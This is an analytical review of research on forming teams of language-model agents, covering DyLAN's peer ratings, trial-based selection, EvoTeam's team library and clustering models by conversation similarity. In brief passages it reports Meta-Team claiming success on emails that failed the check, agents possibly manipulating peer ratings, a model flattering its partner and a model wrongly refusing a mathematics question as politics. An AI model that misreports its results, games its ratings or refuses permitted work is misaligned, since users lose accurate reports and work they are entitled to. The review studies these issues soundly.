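Qwen2.5-72B averaged 91.3% with the selected teams and 90.2% with all the candidates on six sets of questions in general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Random teams of the same size averaged 90.3%, so the gain came from which agents were selected, not from the smaller team size. A single agent that reasoned step by step averaged 89.3%. The selected teams used about ten times as many tokens as that agent to answer the questions, not counting the tokens used to generate candidates. *AgentInit* does not compare its teams with a vote over ten answers from a single model.

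Designing a new team for every question may also be unnecessary. When AgentInit built a team from one sample question and reused it for the whole set, it averaged 90.2%, compared with 89.2% for agents without roles. The reused team therefore kept about half of the improvement.

### Trying agents before buying them

AgentInit's scores depend only on what the descriptions say, so an agent with an impressive description can score well even if it can't do the job. *Automated Composition of Agents* (Yuan, Pahwa and colleagues, 2025) tested this problem with an inventory of about 117 agents, including ten decoys that had no tools but whose descriptions resembled those of useful agents.

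Their "composer" is a planning agent that treats recruitment as a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a limited budget. It reads a description of the work and lists up to six skills, each with an importance rating and some test questions. For each skill, it retrieves agents whose descriptions seem to match, then tests them on the questions. A language model rates each agent as helpful, unhelpful or broken.

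An agent's value, v, is the total importance of the skills it helped with that the team doesn't yet cover. If its price is c, the composer buys it when v/c is at least

Ψ = (Ue/L)ᶻ × L/e

where z is the share of the budget already spent, L and U are the lowest and highest ratios of value to price that the composer allows for, and e is about 2.718. The threshold Ψ rises from L/e, when the budget is untouched, to U when it is nearly gone. The composer therefore buys readily at first and becomes more selective.

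Suppose there are six skills with an importance of 5 each, every agent costs $1, and the budget is $6. Then L is 1 and U is 30. An agent that covers one new skill has a ratio of 5. The composer would buy it after spending $3, when the threshold is 3.3, but not after spending $5, when the threshold is 14.4.

Yuan and colleagues had a supervisor agent lead the chosen agents through simulated conversations with customers, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

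| How the agents were chosen | Budget | Travel tasks completed | Mortgage tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole inventory | No limit | 7% | 7% |
| Closest description for each skill | No limit | 23% | 37% |
| Best set of descriptions | $3 | 16% | 67% |
| Trials | $3 | 23% | 40% |
| Best set of descriptions | $6 | 17% | 70% |
| Trials | $6 | 40% | 87% |

The paper's main claim is that trials raised success on mortgage tasks to 87%, from 37% with the simplest search of descriptions. A better search with the same $6 limit reached 70%, 17 points below trials. On travel tasks, trials beat that better search, which had picked several decoys, by 23 points.

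With only $3 to spend, however, trials did much worse than descriptions on mortgage tasks. The composer has to accept or reject each agent before trying the rest, and $3 buys only three agents. The result may be due to poor early purchases, each of which uses up a third of the budget.

Descriptions were also a poor guide when Yuan and colleagues used the same methods to choose tools for a single agent. For GAIA, matching by description selected a tool that retrieves an article's text but none that searches the web. When they chose tools through trials instead, the selection included web search. The agent then solved 47% of the tasks with four tools priced at $12, the same share as with the full inventory at $398.

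The prices don't include the trials, which took 10 to 30 minutes. In the team experiments, the agents' tools were simulated and every agent cost an arbitrary $1. Like interviews with candidate models, the trials test one agent at a time, so they can't measure how well agents work together, which ratings by colleagues might.

### Keeping teams that worked

Captain Agent stores its teams only for the current task. *EvoTeam* (Cao, He and colleagues, October 2026) keeps a permanent library of teams. Each team has a description of the kind of cooperation it suits, a list of agents, and rules for handing work from one agent to another.

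When a task arrives, a selector agent looks for a suitable team. If it finds none, another agent assembles a provisional one. A "chairman" agent then recruits the members it needs from the roster and assigns the subtasks. Afterwards, separate reflectors use the record of the work to revise the roster, the handover rules and the skills of individual agents. A provisional team enters the library only if a reflector judges it reusable for later tasks.

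Agents keep their skills when they join other teams, but the handover rules stay with the team that developed them. One of the paper's examples, a task to email individual reminders to students, shows why. Meta-Team, an earlier system that also learns from experience, reported sending 62 emails successfully, but the emails failed the benchmark's check. Meta-Team then replaced 119 notes about three of its agents with one new note per agent, which erased advice it had built up on other kinds of work. EvoTeam succeeded on the same task. It gave the team that had done the job one new rule about checking sent messages and left the 198 rules of its six other teams unchanged.

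The main test used GPT-5.6 Luna and four benchmarks covering web research, programming and office applications. EvoTeam learned from 116 mixed practice tasks, then worked on 838 new ones without further learning. It averaged 59.6 out of 100, compared with 55.6 for Meta-Team after the same practice. ReCreate, which used the practice tasks to improve prompts, tools and memory, scored 49.4. A fixed team scored 52.1 and a single agent 47.1, but neither had any practice, so EvoTeam's lead over them combines the effects of teamwork and experience.

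On GAIA, removing the handover rules lowered EvoTeam's score from 77 to 67, and removing the team library as well lowered it to 61. Learning how to pass on work therefore contributed more here than learning which agents to group together. On a set of code-reorganising tasks, however, EvoTeam did slightly better without the rules. The paper compares costs after mixed practice on two kinds of task. EvoTeam cost less per task than Meta-Team and ReCreate on both, but the comparison leaves out the single agent.

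### How much depends on the planner

Even with better evidence about candidates, a system still needs a good planner. Captain Agent's reflector reads the team's conversation, so it is more likely to notice a contradiction than a requirement that Captain Agent never mentioned. If the knapsack composer leaves a skill off its list, no trial will test for it. EvoTeam is partly protected against such omissions because its reflectors learned how each practice task had been scored, but a firm may not have scores for its own work.

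*MALBO*, a master's thesis (Sabbatella, 2025), estimated how much the planner's underlying model matters. The team had a manager, a search agent, a "reformulator" that wrote the final answer, and two agents whose model stayed fixed. Ten models were available for each of the three main roles, giving 1,000 possible teams. Sabbatella tested 30 of them on ten GAIA questions each. Half of these teams were chosen at random, and Bayesian optimisation chose the rest by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using it to pick a promising next team.

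The statistical model also estimates how sensitive a team's success is to five features of the language model in each role: three benchmark scores and two prices. The sensitivities add up to 20.2 for the manager, 9.8 for the search agent and 8.2 for the reformulator. The choice of manager therefore mattered slightly more than the other two choices combined, which total 18.0. (The thesis's text describes the manager's figure as more than double the combined total, but its own numbers contradict this.)

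This evidence is thin, because Sabbatella estimated 15 sensitivities from 30 teams and a single question changed a team's score by ten points. High sensitivity also doesn't guarantee that a stronger manager makes a better team. The feature with the highest sensitivity was the manager's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The top team score was five out of ten, and the cheapest team to reach it had Claude 3.5 Haiku as its manager, even though Haiku ranked seventh of the ten models on MMLU-Pro. The teams' roles were also fixed in advance, so the estimate doesn't cover a manager's ability to decide which roles a task needs.

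Song and colleagues' tests of Captain Agent give a more direct comparison, but they are also small. With Llama 3 70B as both captain and members, the team solved 8 of 17 mathematics problems. Using GPT-4 as the captain raised this to 9, and using it for the members too raised it to 14. In data analysis, changing only the captain raised the score from 57% to 80%, although some of that gain may come from the variation between runs that also affected the test of static teams. A strong planner seems to have helped weaker members organise an analysis, but it barely improved their results in mathematics.

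## DyLAN, which keeps the agents whose colleagues rate them useful

Unlike the knapsack composer, DyLAN (Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network) tries out its candidates as a group. *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes its two stages. In the first, all the candidates work on the task in a trial run and rate one another's answers. A program turns the ratings into a score for each agent and keeps the highest-scoring agents. In the second, this smaller team does the actual work.

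### How the agents work through a question

Both stages use a layered network. Each layer is one round of work, and each node is one agent in that round. A link between two nodes means that the later agent reads the earlier one's answer. On a multiple-choice question, a team of four goes through up to four rounds:

1. Each agent answers alone.
2. Each agent reads the first answers, in shuffled order, and gives an updated one.
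3. A ranker, which is a separate call to a language model, picks the two best answers. Only the agents that wrote them continue, and they answer again.
4. These two agents answer a last time, and the most common answer becomes the team's.

The team stops early if more than two-thirds of the agents in a round agree. Liu and colleagues took this threshold from research on computer networks, where a group needs at least 3p + 1 members to tolerate p faulty ones. A team of four can therefore stop when three members agree. Two correct programs rarely match word for word, so DyLAN treats two code answers as the same if their text-similarity score exceeds 0.9.

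### From ratings to a score

To collect ratings, Liu and colleagues add one sentence to the prompt, which tells each agent to score the previous round's answers from 1 to 5. A program scales each agent's ratings so that they add up to 1, then passes credit backwards through the rounds. In the last round, the agents that gave the team's answer share one unit of credit equally. For earlier rounds, the rule is

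I(t − 1, i) = Σⱼ I(t, j) × w(t − 1, i, j)

where I(t, j) is agent j's credit in round t, and w(t − 1, i, j) is the scaled rating that j gave to i's answer in the round before. A rating therefore counts for more when the rater has more credit. An agent's total over all rounds is its Agent Importance Score.

Suppose agents A, B and C work on an arithmetic question for two rounds. In the second round, A and B answer 12 and C answers 15, so A and B get 0.5 each and C gets nothing. The formula covers every answer from the previous round, including the rater's own:

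| | A's first answer | B's first answer | C's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating by A (scaled) | 5 (0.5) | 4 (0.4) | 1 (0.1) |
| Rating by B (scaled) | 4 (0.4) | 4 (0.4) | 2 (0.2) |
| Rating by C (scaled) | 2 (0.2) | 3 (0.3) | 5 (0.5) |
| Credit in round 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Credit in round 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Importance score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

For example, A's credit in round 1 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.45. If the team has room for two agents, DyLAN drops C.

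C gave its own answer the top rating, but this had no effect because C had no credit in round 2. The rule limits the damage from an agent that is wrong and rates itself highly. However, the calculation never uses the correct answer, so if that answer were 15, DyLAN would still drop C, the only agent that gave it. This is one way a team can fail to defer to its best member.

### Tests with GPT-3.5

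Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 on four benchmarks: HumanEval; WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent has to buy the right product; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects; and MATH, a set of mathematics problems. For MATH, the table shows the results with the better of two sets of example solutions in the prompt.

| Task | One agent | Strongest alternative tested | DyLAN | DyLAN's model calls |
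|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 73.2% | 81.1% (48 calls) | 82.9% | 16.85 |
| WebShop | 28% | 40% (32.40 calls) | 42% | 24.85 |
| MMLU | 66.4% | 69.3% (12 calls) | 70.5% | 4.39 |
| MATH | 34.1% | 36.5% (3.67 calls) | 37.6% | 6.21 |

DyLAN led on all four, and on all but MATH it used fewer calls than the alternative in the table. Some of the leads are tiny. WebShop had only 50 tasks, so a difference of two percentage points is one purchase. When Liu and colleagues switched the HumanEval team to GPT-4, it solved 92.1% of the problems. Reflexion, in which a single agent revises its own work after feedback, had solved 91.4% with GPT-4. That is one problem fewer, but Reflexion used less than half as many calls.

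The call counts also suggest that the agents rarely collaborated on MMLU. Without the early stop, a question took 13 calls: four in each of the first two rounds, one for the ranker and two in each of the last two rounds. The average was 4.39, so most questions ended after the first round, before any agent had read another's answer. On those questions, DyLAN was a majority vote among four prompts on the same model. Self-consistency with four samples would be a natural baseline, but Liu and colleagues did not include it on MMLU.

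### How much selection added

The paper's abstract reports that choosing a team improved accuracy by up to 25.0% on specific MMLU subjects. This is the gain in percentage points on college mathematics, the best of five subjects that the paper examines in detail:

| MMLU subject | All seven candidates | Selected four |
|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| Management | 76.2% | 90.5% |
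| High school statistics | 65.1% | 74.4% |
| Clinical knowledge | 69.8% | 75.5% |
| Public relations | 54.5% | 59.1% |
| These five together | 63.5% | 73.6% |
| All subjects | 69.5% | 70.5% |

Across all subjects, selection raised accuracy by one percentage point, compared with a maximum of 25 points in a single subject. Liu and colleagues used only a fifth of MMLU's questions, which leaves few per subject. The percentages for college mathematics are consistent with 8 correct answers out of 20 before selection and 13 after. Those for the five subjects together are consistent with 101 correct answers out of 159 before selection and 117 after.

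Selection helped more on other tasks. On HumanEval, cutting the candidates from 12 to 8 raised accuracy from 76.2% to 82.9%. On WebShop, cutting them from 8 to 4 raised the average reward, which measures how well the purchase fits the request, from 53.0 to 68.3.

The best evidence for DyLAN's selection method is a comparison with other ways of picking the same number of agents. On the five MMLU subjects, random teams scored 64.8%, teams that GPT-4 picked from the candidates' descriptions scored 66.7%, and DyLAN's teams scored 73.6%. On HumanEval, the figures were 75.6%, 78.0% and 82.9%. GPT-4 had not picked the unit tester or the syntax checker, two candidates with tools for checking code. As in Yuan and colleagues' trials, evidence of what agents did was more useful than their descriptions.

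Liu and colleagues ran the trials on the same questions they later used for testing, but without the correct answers. The result doesn't depend much on this overlap, since teams chosen from trials on a tenth of the questions scored 72.2% on the five subjects and 82.3% on HumanEval.

The main results leave out the calls made during the trials. On MMLU, a trial with the seven candidates used 8.30 calls per question. Running a trial on every question would bring the total to 12.69 calls per question, slightly more than the 12 that a debate between agents used. Running trials on a tenth of the questions would add an average of only 0.83 calls per question.

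DyLAN did not select agents for MATH. Early experiments with experts in fields such as algebra and geometry brought no significant improvement, so Liu and colleagues used four agents with identical prompts. The 3.5-point gain on MATH therefore came from repeated answers, discussion and the ranker.

### Results with newer models

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) reimplemented DyLAN for *MASLab*, a collection of more than 20 methods that all run under the same conditions. These are the averages over ten benchmarks:

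| Model | One answer | Self-consistency | DyLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9% | 61.6% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.1% | 63.8% | 61.5% |

DyLAN roughly tied with self-consistency on one model and did worse than a single answer on the other. *MASLab* doesn't list DyLAN among the methods that need optimising before use, so these runs probably covered only the second stage. They are therefore evidence against the layered discussion, not against selecting members. DyLAN's rank on MATH also depended on how answers were scored. It ranked fifth when a language model checked them and third under the answer-matching rule from DyLAN's own code.

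In October 2026, Li, Duan and colleagues ran DyLAN with GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout for *UMAS*, a study of how to estimate a team's uncertainty. They report that DyLAN and debate improve accuracy over a single model but add significant overhead.

### Roles from a designer, members from a trial

Furuya and Kitagawa list DyLAN among the top-down methods. Its candidate agents support this classification, because DyLAN can select only from roles that someone has already written. For MMLU, the candidates were seven prompts on one model, which Liu and colleagues matched to the dataset's categories: mathematician, programmer, lawyer, historian, economist, psychologist and doctor.

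DyLAN selects agents by their behaviour in a trial rather than by which roles a subject seems to need. Its team for college mathematics consisted of an economist, a lawyer, a programmer and a mathematician, and the doctor's best subject was high school computer science. A planner working from job titles would be unlikely to have made these choices. DyLAN still lies between the two approaches, because a designer decides which agents can be considered.

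The odd teams may also be due to chance. When every candidate runs on the same model, the real differences between them are probably small, and 20 questions are too few to measure small differences. The formula would work equally well with candidates that run on different models. DyLAN would then be fully bottom-up, like Furuya and Kitagawa's method, which selects models by how similar their contributions to a conversation are.

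### What counts as a contribution

DyLAN assumes that agents rate useful colleagues highly. Testing this requires a separate measure of usefulness. The simplest is leave-one-out: run the team with and without an agent, and compare the scores. A more thorough measure is the Shapley value, an agent's average marginal contribution over all possible teams. With n agents, and v(S) as the score of team S, agent i's Shapley value is

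φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every team S that doesn't include i, including the empty one.

The two measures differ when agents duplicate each other. Suppose two agents hold the same document and either can answer the question alone. Removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so leave-one-out gives both a contribution of 0. The Shapley value averages what each agent adds over the two orders in which they could join. The first to join adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each gets 0.5. A firm that relied on leave-one-out might drop both agents and lose the document.

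Liu and colleagues compared their importance score with Shapley values for three randomly chosen teams of three. They measured the difference by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. When at least one member's role matched the subject, the divergence was 0.000229 for the importance score and 0.000359 for an equal split of the credit. When no role matched, it was 0.000347 for the score and 0.000327 for the equal split. The ratings therefore contained some information when the team included a relevant expert, but did slightly worse than an equal split when it did not.

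On many questions, the score may have reflected only which agents were in the majority, not how their colleagues rated them. The seven-agent trials averaged 8.30 calls, just over one per agent, so most of them probably stopped after the first round, before the agents had rated each other.

### Biases in the ratings

When agents do rate each other, known biases can affect the ratings. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) lists three in language models that judge answers: they are influenced by the order of the answers, prefer their own, and react to who wrote an answer or how it looks. Its remedies are random order, hidden identities and a ban on self-rating. DyLAN shuffles the answers, but its formula includes self-ratings.

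*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) measures how a model's ratings of the same answer change when it sees context from peers, and treats this sensitivity as specific to each judge. In DyLAN, every rater sees the other answers, so no rating is independent of them. If agents knew that ratings decided who stayed, they could try to manipulate the ratings. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) has an outside judge score each agent's contribution and hides the scores from the agents to prevent this.

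DyLAN also rates agents on their answers, so an agent that judges others well but answers badly gets no credit for its judgement. Such judgement can help a team. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents propose plans and score one another's proposals, and Shapley values showed that the largest agent contributed through its scoring even when a smaller, cheaper agent did the task.

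### Removing agents for real

In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested every possible subset of agents from teams of four or five workers, some with an added orchestrator, on planning, office work, web research and programming. The agents used GPT-5.4.

They also tested a shortcut based on an idea from *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (2025). Instead of running the smaller team, they had a language model predict how the team would have done without an agent. On the planning tasks, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the smaller team failed. GPT-5.4 was no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Predicting a team's result is harder than rating an answer from 1 to 5, so this is only indirect evidence about DyLAN. Still, it suggests that a model's assessment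 of other agents is a poor substitute for running the team without them.

Real leave-one-out runs ranked agents much as Shapley values did, with an average correlation of 0.82. But in office work, where two agents had the same role and tools, the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.50, depending on how Lu and colleagues changed an agent.

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, removing an agent had a negative effect in 91% of the combinations of agent and team structure, whereas DyLAN's teams improved when they shrank. This is probably partly because most of Lu and colleagues' agents had tools that some of their teammates lacked. In programming, for example, only one agent could write code. DyLAN's candidates for MMLU differed only in their prompts, so the team lost no abilities when three of them were dropped.

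Even removing an agent and measuring the drop in score doesn't isolate the value of what the agent said. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that deleting an agent changes what every later agent reads, so the drop also reflects that disruption.

### What each measure costs

Scoring n agents takes n + 1 runs of the team with leave-one-out and 2ⁿ − 1 with the Shapley value. For DyLAN's seven candidates, that would be 8 and 127 runs. *HiveMind* (2025) reduces the Shapley count to 49 for one seven-agent workflow by skipping subsets of agents that can't produce an output. DyLAN needs one run, and its ratings add only a sentence to each prompt and a few numbers to each reply.

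Lu and colleagues report that on the planning tasks, computing Shapley values cost $264, leave-one-out cost $57, and having a judge predict the results of the same single removals cost $0.81. On web research, the three methods cost $1,417, $513 and $1.17.

In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) compare methods on 50 medical questions, with teams of three agents:

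| Method | Model calls per question | Agreement with the Shapley ranking (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 95.9 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 54.8 | 0.575 |
| One judge reads the record | 13.7 | 0.479 |
| Tracing statements to their sources (SLIC) | 13.7 | 0.814 |

The paper's own method, SLIC, traces each statement that earned marks in the final answer back to the agents that supplied its content. It used as few resources as asking a judge for an overall impression and came much closer to the Shapley ranking. The test suited SLIC, though, because the three agents worked separately on different parts of the question, and tracing is harder when agents rewrite each other's work.

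Unlike leave-one-out runs and Shapley values, DyLAN's ratings don't require correct answers, so they are most useful to a firm that has none. A firm with even a few dozen scored examples can check DyLAN's choice by running the full team and the selected team on them. This takes two runs per example, however many candidates there are.

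## Grouping models by how they talk to each other

The method in *The Geometry of Dialogue*, from October 2025, doesn't require the pre-written candidate roles or the trial task that DyLAN does. Furuya and Kitagawa, who work at Hitachi, had models talk to each other in pairs, measured how similar the messages in each conversation were, and grouped the models whose conversations scored highest into possible teams.

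In their view, top-down systems such as AutoAgents and Captain Agent take too little account of how well the models suit each other. A firm could also group its models by what it knows about them, but developers of commercial models reveal little about their training, and benchmarking requires test questions for every kind of work. Comparing two models through a conversation requires only access to both.

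The method assumes that constructive conversations stay close to one subject and that similar models are more likely to have them. The second assumption comes from an analogy with people, who communicate more easily when they share background knowledge. This assumption conflicts with the argument for choosing models that make different mistakes, which is how *Which Models Work Well Together?* selects them.

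### From a conversation to a number

One model in each pair, picked at random, opens with a fixed message asking its partner to propose a question for discussion. The instructions tell both models to be concise and as critical as possible, which is meant to stop them from flattering each other. They also tell the models to write "END DISCUSSION" if they have nothing left to discuss or the conversation becomes unclear. A conversation lasts at most five turns, with one message from each model per turn.

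A program then converts every message into an embedding and compares the two messages in each turn by cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The relationship value of models i and j is the sum over the K complete turns of their conversation:

rᵢⱼ = Σₖ cos(f(u₂ₖ₋₁), f(u₂ₖ))

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the messages in order, and f(u) is the embedding of message u.

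Suppose two models talk for five turns with similarities of 0.86, 0.83, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.85. Their relationship value for that conversation is the sum, 4.26. Furuya and Kitagawa ran five conversations per pair and averaged the values. If the other four values were 4.31, 4.22, 4.28 and 2.58, the last being lower because the conversation ended after three turns, the pair's final value would be 19.65 / 5 = 3.93.

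The formula compares the second speaker's messages with the ones they answer, but never compares the first speaker's replies with the messages before them. The first speaker's message in the first turn is the fixed opening, so the first-turn comparison includes nothing the first speaker wrote.

### From numbers to clusters

Furuya and Kitagawa turned the relationship values into a graph in which each model is a node and each link is weighted by the pair's value. They kept only the links at or above the median weight. Ten models form 45 pairs, so 23 links remain if no values are tied.

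They then looked for communities, or clusters, which are groups of nodes with strong links inside the group and weak ones to the rest. They used the Louvain method, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* and tried out on the calls of 2.6 million Belgian mobile phone customers. It searches for clusters with high modularity:

Q = (1/2m) Σ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m]

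Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between i and j (0 if there is none), kᵢ is the total weight of i's links, m is the total weight of all links, and the sum covers pairs in the same cluster. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the expected weight between i and j if links formed at random. Each model starts as its own cluster. The program moves models one at a time into whichever neighbouring cluster raises Q most, then treats the finished clusters as single nodes and repeats.

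If the 23 links had an average weight of 4.1, the expected weight between two typical models would be about 1.9. Putting two linked models in the same cluster would then add about 2.2 to the term for that pair, and putting two unlinked models together would subtract 1.9. The clusters therefore depend mainly on which pairs have a similarity above the median, and a tiny difference can decide that for pairs near the median.

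The clusters can also depend on chance. Furuya and Kitagawa used NetworkX's *louvain communities*, which, according to its documentation, visits the nodes in a random order that can affect the clusters. They don't report repeating this step with different orders, which would take almost no time for ten models.

### Ten small models, three topics

The ten models had between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and most dated from 2024. Five were general-purpose models, two specialised in mathematics and three in medicine. Furuya and Kitagawa ran the whole procedure separately for conversations with no set topic, conversations about mathematics and conversations about medicine.

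The open conversations produced mixed clusters that didn't match the specialities. The conversations about mathematics produced these three:

- Qwen2 7B, Qwen2 0.5B, Qwen2-Math 7B and Mathstral 7B
- Mistral 7B, BioMistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Bio-Medical-Llama 3 8B
- Gemma 3 1B and MedGemma 4B

The first cluster contains both mathematics models, but also every Qwen2 model, including one with only half a billion parameters. The clusters match the model families, except that Mathstral is separated from its relatives, Mistral and BioMistral. Furuya and Kitagawa treat this match as evidence for the method. It could also mean that the method partly detects a shared writing style, and a firm can tell which models are related from their names.

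Family explains less of the medical result. There, MedGemma and Bio-Medical-Llama joined Mistral 7B and left their own relatives in other clusters. BioMistral, the third medical model, landed in a general cluster. Furuya and Kitagawa attribute this to its weaker performance on medical questions. (Their list of medical clusters names only nine of the ten models and leaves out Qwen2-Math.)

### How the clusters scored

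For the test, the members of each team answered separately and then voted. Mathematics and medicine each had five sets of questions, three from MMLU and two from other benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy:

| Team | Answers per question | Mathematics | Medicine | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster from mathematics conversations | 4 | 56.7% | 63.7% | 60.2% |
| Cluster from medical conversations | 3 | 44.5% | 73.8% | 59.1% |
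| Best cluster from open conversations | 4 | 52.2% | 69.8% | 61.0% |
| Hand-picked mathematics models | 2 | 56.9% | 56.1% | 56.5% |
| Hand-picked medical models | 3 | 39.3% | 76.4% | 57.9% |
| Random trios | 3 | 48.2% | 60.7% | 54.4% |
| All ten models | 10 | 51.8% | 70.1% | 60.9% |
| Best single model (Qwen2 7B) | 10 | 56.1% | 67.1% | 61.6% |

The mathematics cluster came within 0.2 points of the hand-picked team, although nobody told the program which models specialised in mathematics. The medical cluster came within 2.6 points of its hand-picked team. Both beat random trios, by 8.5 and 13.1 points, but random trios are a weak baseline because just over half of all possible trios contain at least one of the pool's two very small models. The random score also averages only five of the 120 possible trios.

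The results are less impressive against a single model. Qwen2 7B, answering each question ten times, was 0.6 points behind the mathematics cluster and had the highest average over all tasks. The cluster needed only four answers per question, so it may use less compute, although Furuya and Kitagawa didn't test Qwen2 7B with four.

In medicine, the cluster beat Qwen2 7B by 6.7 points, but Qwen2 7B is a general-purpose model. The natural baseline would be the cluster's best medical model, answering each question several times. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the cluster outperformed its strongest member or whether the gain came from that member alone. The mathematics test likewise lacks this comparison with Qwen2-Math.

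Another comparison casts doubt on the value of the medical conversations. The conversations about mathematics produced a cluster of Mistral, Llama and their two medical relatives. This cluster scored 72.2% on medicine, only 1.6 points below the team formed from the medical conversations.

The teams also differed in size, which affects a vote. The hand-picked mathematics team had two members, so any disagreement was a tie, and a team of four can split two against two. Furuya and Kitagawa don't say how they broke ties.

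### What the similarity score rewards

Because the relationship value is a sum, longer conversations get higher values. The embedding model in the experiment, multilingual-e5-large, worsens this problem by giving high similarity scores even to unrelated texts. In *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a user named GiliGold reported scores of 0.79 for "armadillo" and "read", and 0.75 for a sentence about company profits and one about painting. A developer of the model replied that a training setting causes scores to fall between about 0.7 and 1.0, and that only their order matters.

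The order of individual similarity scores may be informative, but their sum also depends on the length of the conversation. Five turns of unrelated messages scoring 0.75 each total 3.75, while four turns of closely matched messages scoring 0.93 each total 3.72. Dividing by the number of turns would remove the effect of length, but it might also remove useful information. The models were instructed to stop when a conversation became unclear, so a long conversation could equally indicate a good match or a weak model that ignored the instruction.

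Agreement can also raise the score, because a reply that repeats the other model's words will be close to them in meaning even if it adds nothing. Furuya and Kitagawa acknowledge that two models that simply agree with each other could get a high value, and they suggest looking for measures of constructive progress instead. In one of their own examples, Mathstral proposed a question about complex numbers, and Qwen2-Math, despite its instructions to be critical, answered "That's a great question!" and restated the topic.

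In Furuya and Kitagawa's example of a bad match, Gemma 3 1B asked how anyone could prove that mathematical reality exists apart from human interpretation, and Qwen2-Math replied that it couldn't discuss politics. They attribute the reply to mismatched specialised knowledge, but it looks more like a faulty refusal.

A larger gap between the theory and the test is that the method selects models that should talk well together, but the members of the voting teams never talked. The results support the narrower claim that the conversations can help sort models by what they are good at. Testing whether good conversations lead to good collaboration would require the members to work together, for example in a debate over several rounds. Furuya and Kitagawa leave that to future work.

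### Which cluster should do the job?

The method produces several clusters but has no rule for choosing one. After the conversations about mathematics, the three clusters scored 56.7%, 41.3% and 37.4% on mathematics. Picking one at random would give an average of 45.1%, which is worse than the 48.2% for random trios. In medicine, a randomly picked cluster would average 59.3%, compared with 60.7% for random trios. Picking the largest cluster wouldn't help either. In mathematics, the two largest are the best and the worst, and in medicine the largest scored 66.3%, slightly below Qwen2 7B.

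Recognising the mathematics cluster by the word "Math" in its models' names relies on the prior knowledge that the method is supposed to make unnecessary. A small set of questions with known answers would also show which cluster to choose, but a firm that has such questions could use them to test the ten models directly.

Direct testing may also take less computation. Ten models form 45 pairs, and five conversations per pair make 225 conversations per topic. Each conversation has up to nine model messages after the fixed opening, for a maximum of 2,025. With about the same number of model calls, each of the ten models could answer 200 test questions. A pool of 100 models has 4,950 pairs and needs 24,750 conversations, or up to 222,750 messages, enough for each model to answer more than 2,200 questions. Adding one model to that pool would take another 500 conversations, and the new values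 would shift the median, which could break or create links between the older models.

Furuya and Kitagawa name this growth in computation as the main limitation of their approach. They suggest borrowing from NN-Descent, an algorithm that finds similar items without comparing every pair. It first compares each item with its neighbours' neighbours, on the assumption that these are likely to be neighbours too. Furuya and Kitagawa report that early trials reduced the number of conversations and produced clusters similar to those from conversations on a set topic, but give no figures.

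They also say that the method needs further tests with other embedding models, thresholds and clustering algorithms.

### A catalogue for a planner

Furuya and Kitagawa propose a hybrid in which a planner divides the task into roles and then consults a catalogue of promising subteams. They don't expect conversations to replace top-down planning. They also suggest combining clusters, such as a mathematics cluster and a medical one for a problem that needs both.

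For the supply contract, the planner might give the penalty calculation to a mathematics cluster and the search for termination clauses to a cluster formed from conversations about law. Each job would require three or four answers instead of one, which makes sense only where the subteam clearly outperforms its best member.

The catalogue would also need labels, like the descriptions in EvoTeam's library. A topic alone wouldn't be enough, because each topic produces both good and bad clusters. Furuya and Kitagawa haven't tested their hybrid, so it isn't known whether a planner would make better choices among clusters than among individual models.

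### Synergy graphs from robotics

Graphs of how well agents combine are older than language-model teams. Liemhetcharat and Veloso (2012), in *Modeling and Learning Synergy for Team Formation with Heterogeneous Agents*, learned such graphs from the results of small teams. In their synergy graph, each agent has an ability score with some random variation, and agents that work well together are close to each other. The expected result of a pair is

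w(d) × (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two agents' average abilities, d is the number of links on the shortest path between them, and w(d) is a weight that shrinks with distance, such as 1/d. The expected result of a larger team is the average over its pairs.

In their example, two neighbouring agents have an average ability of 5 each, so together they score 10. Adding an agent with an ability of 23 that is four links from both gives (10 + 28/4 + 28/4) / 3 = 8. Adding an agent with an ability of 20 that is next to both gives (10 + 25 + 25) / 3 = 20, so the less able agent is the better choice.

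To learn the graph, a program starts with random links and estimates the abilities that best fit the observed scores of pairs and trios. It then adds or removes a link, re-estimates the abilities, and tends to keep changes that make the observed scores more likely. A second search uses the finished graph to find the best team of a given size.

Liemhetcharat and Veloso tested this in simulations with four to ten robots, scoring teams from 0 (the worst possible) to 100 (the best possible). Teams chosen using the learned graphs scored between 93 and 97. Teams from ASyMTRe, an established method for forming robot teams, scored between 59 and 64, even though it was given the robots' true probabilities of success. The comparison somewhat favours synergy graphs, since ASyMTRe also plans the robots' actions and its designers had a slightly different goal. Liemhetcharat and Luo later applied the same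 model to data from professional games in *Applying the Synergy Graph Model to Human Basketball*.

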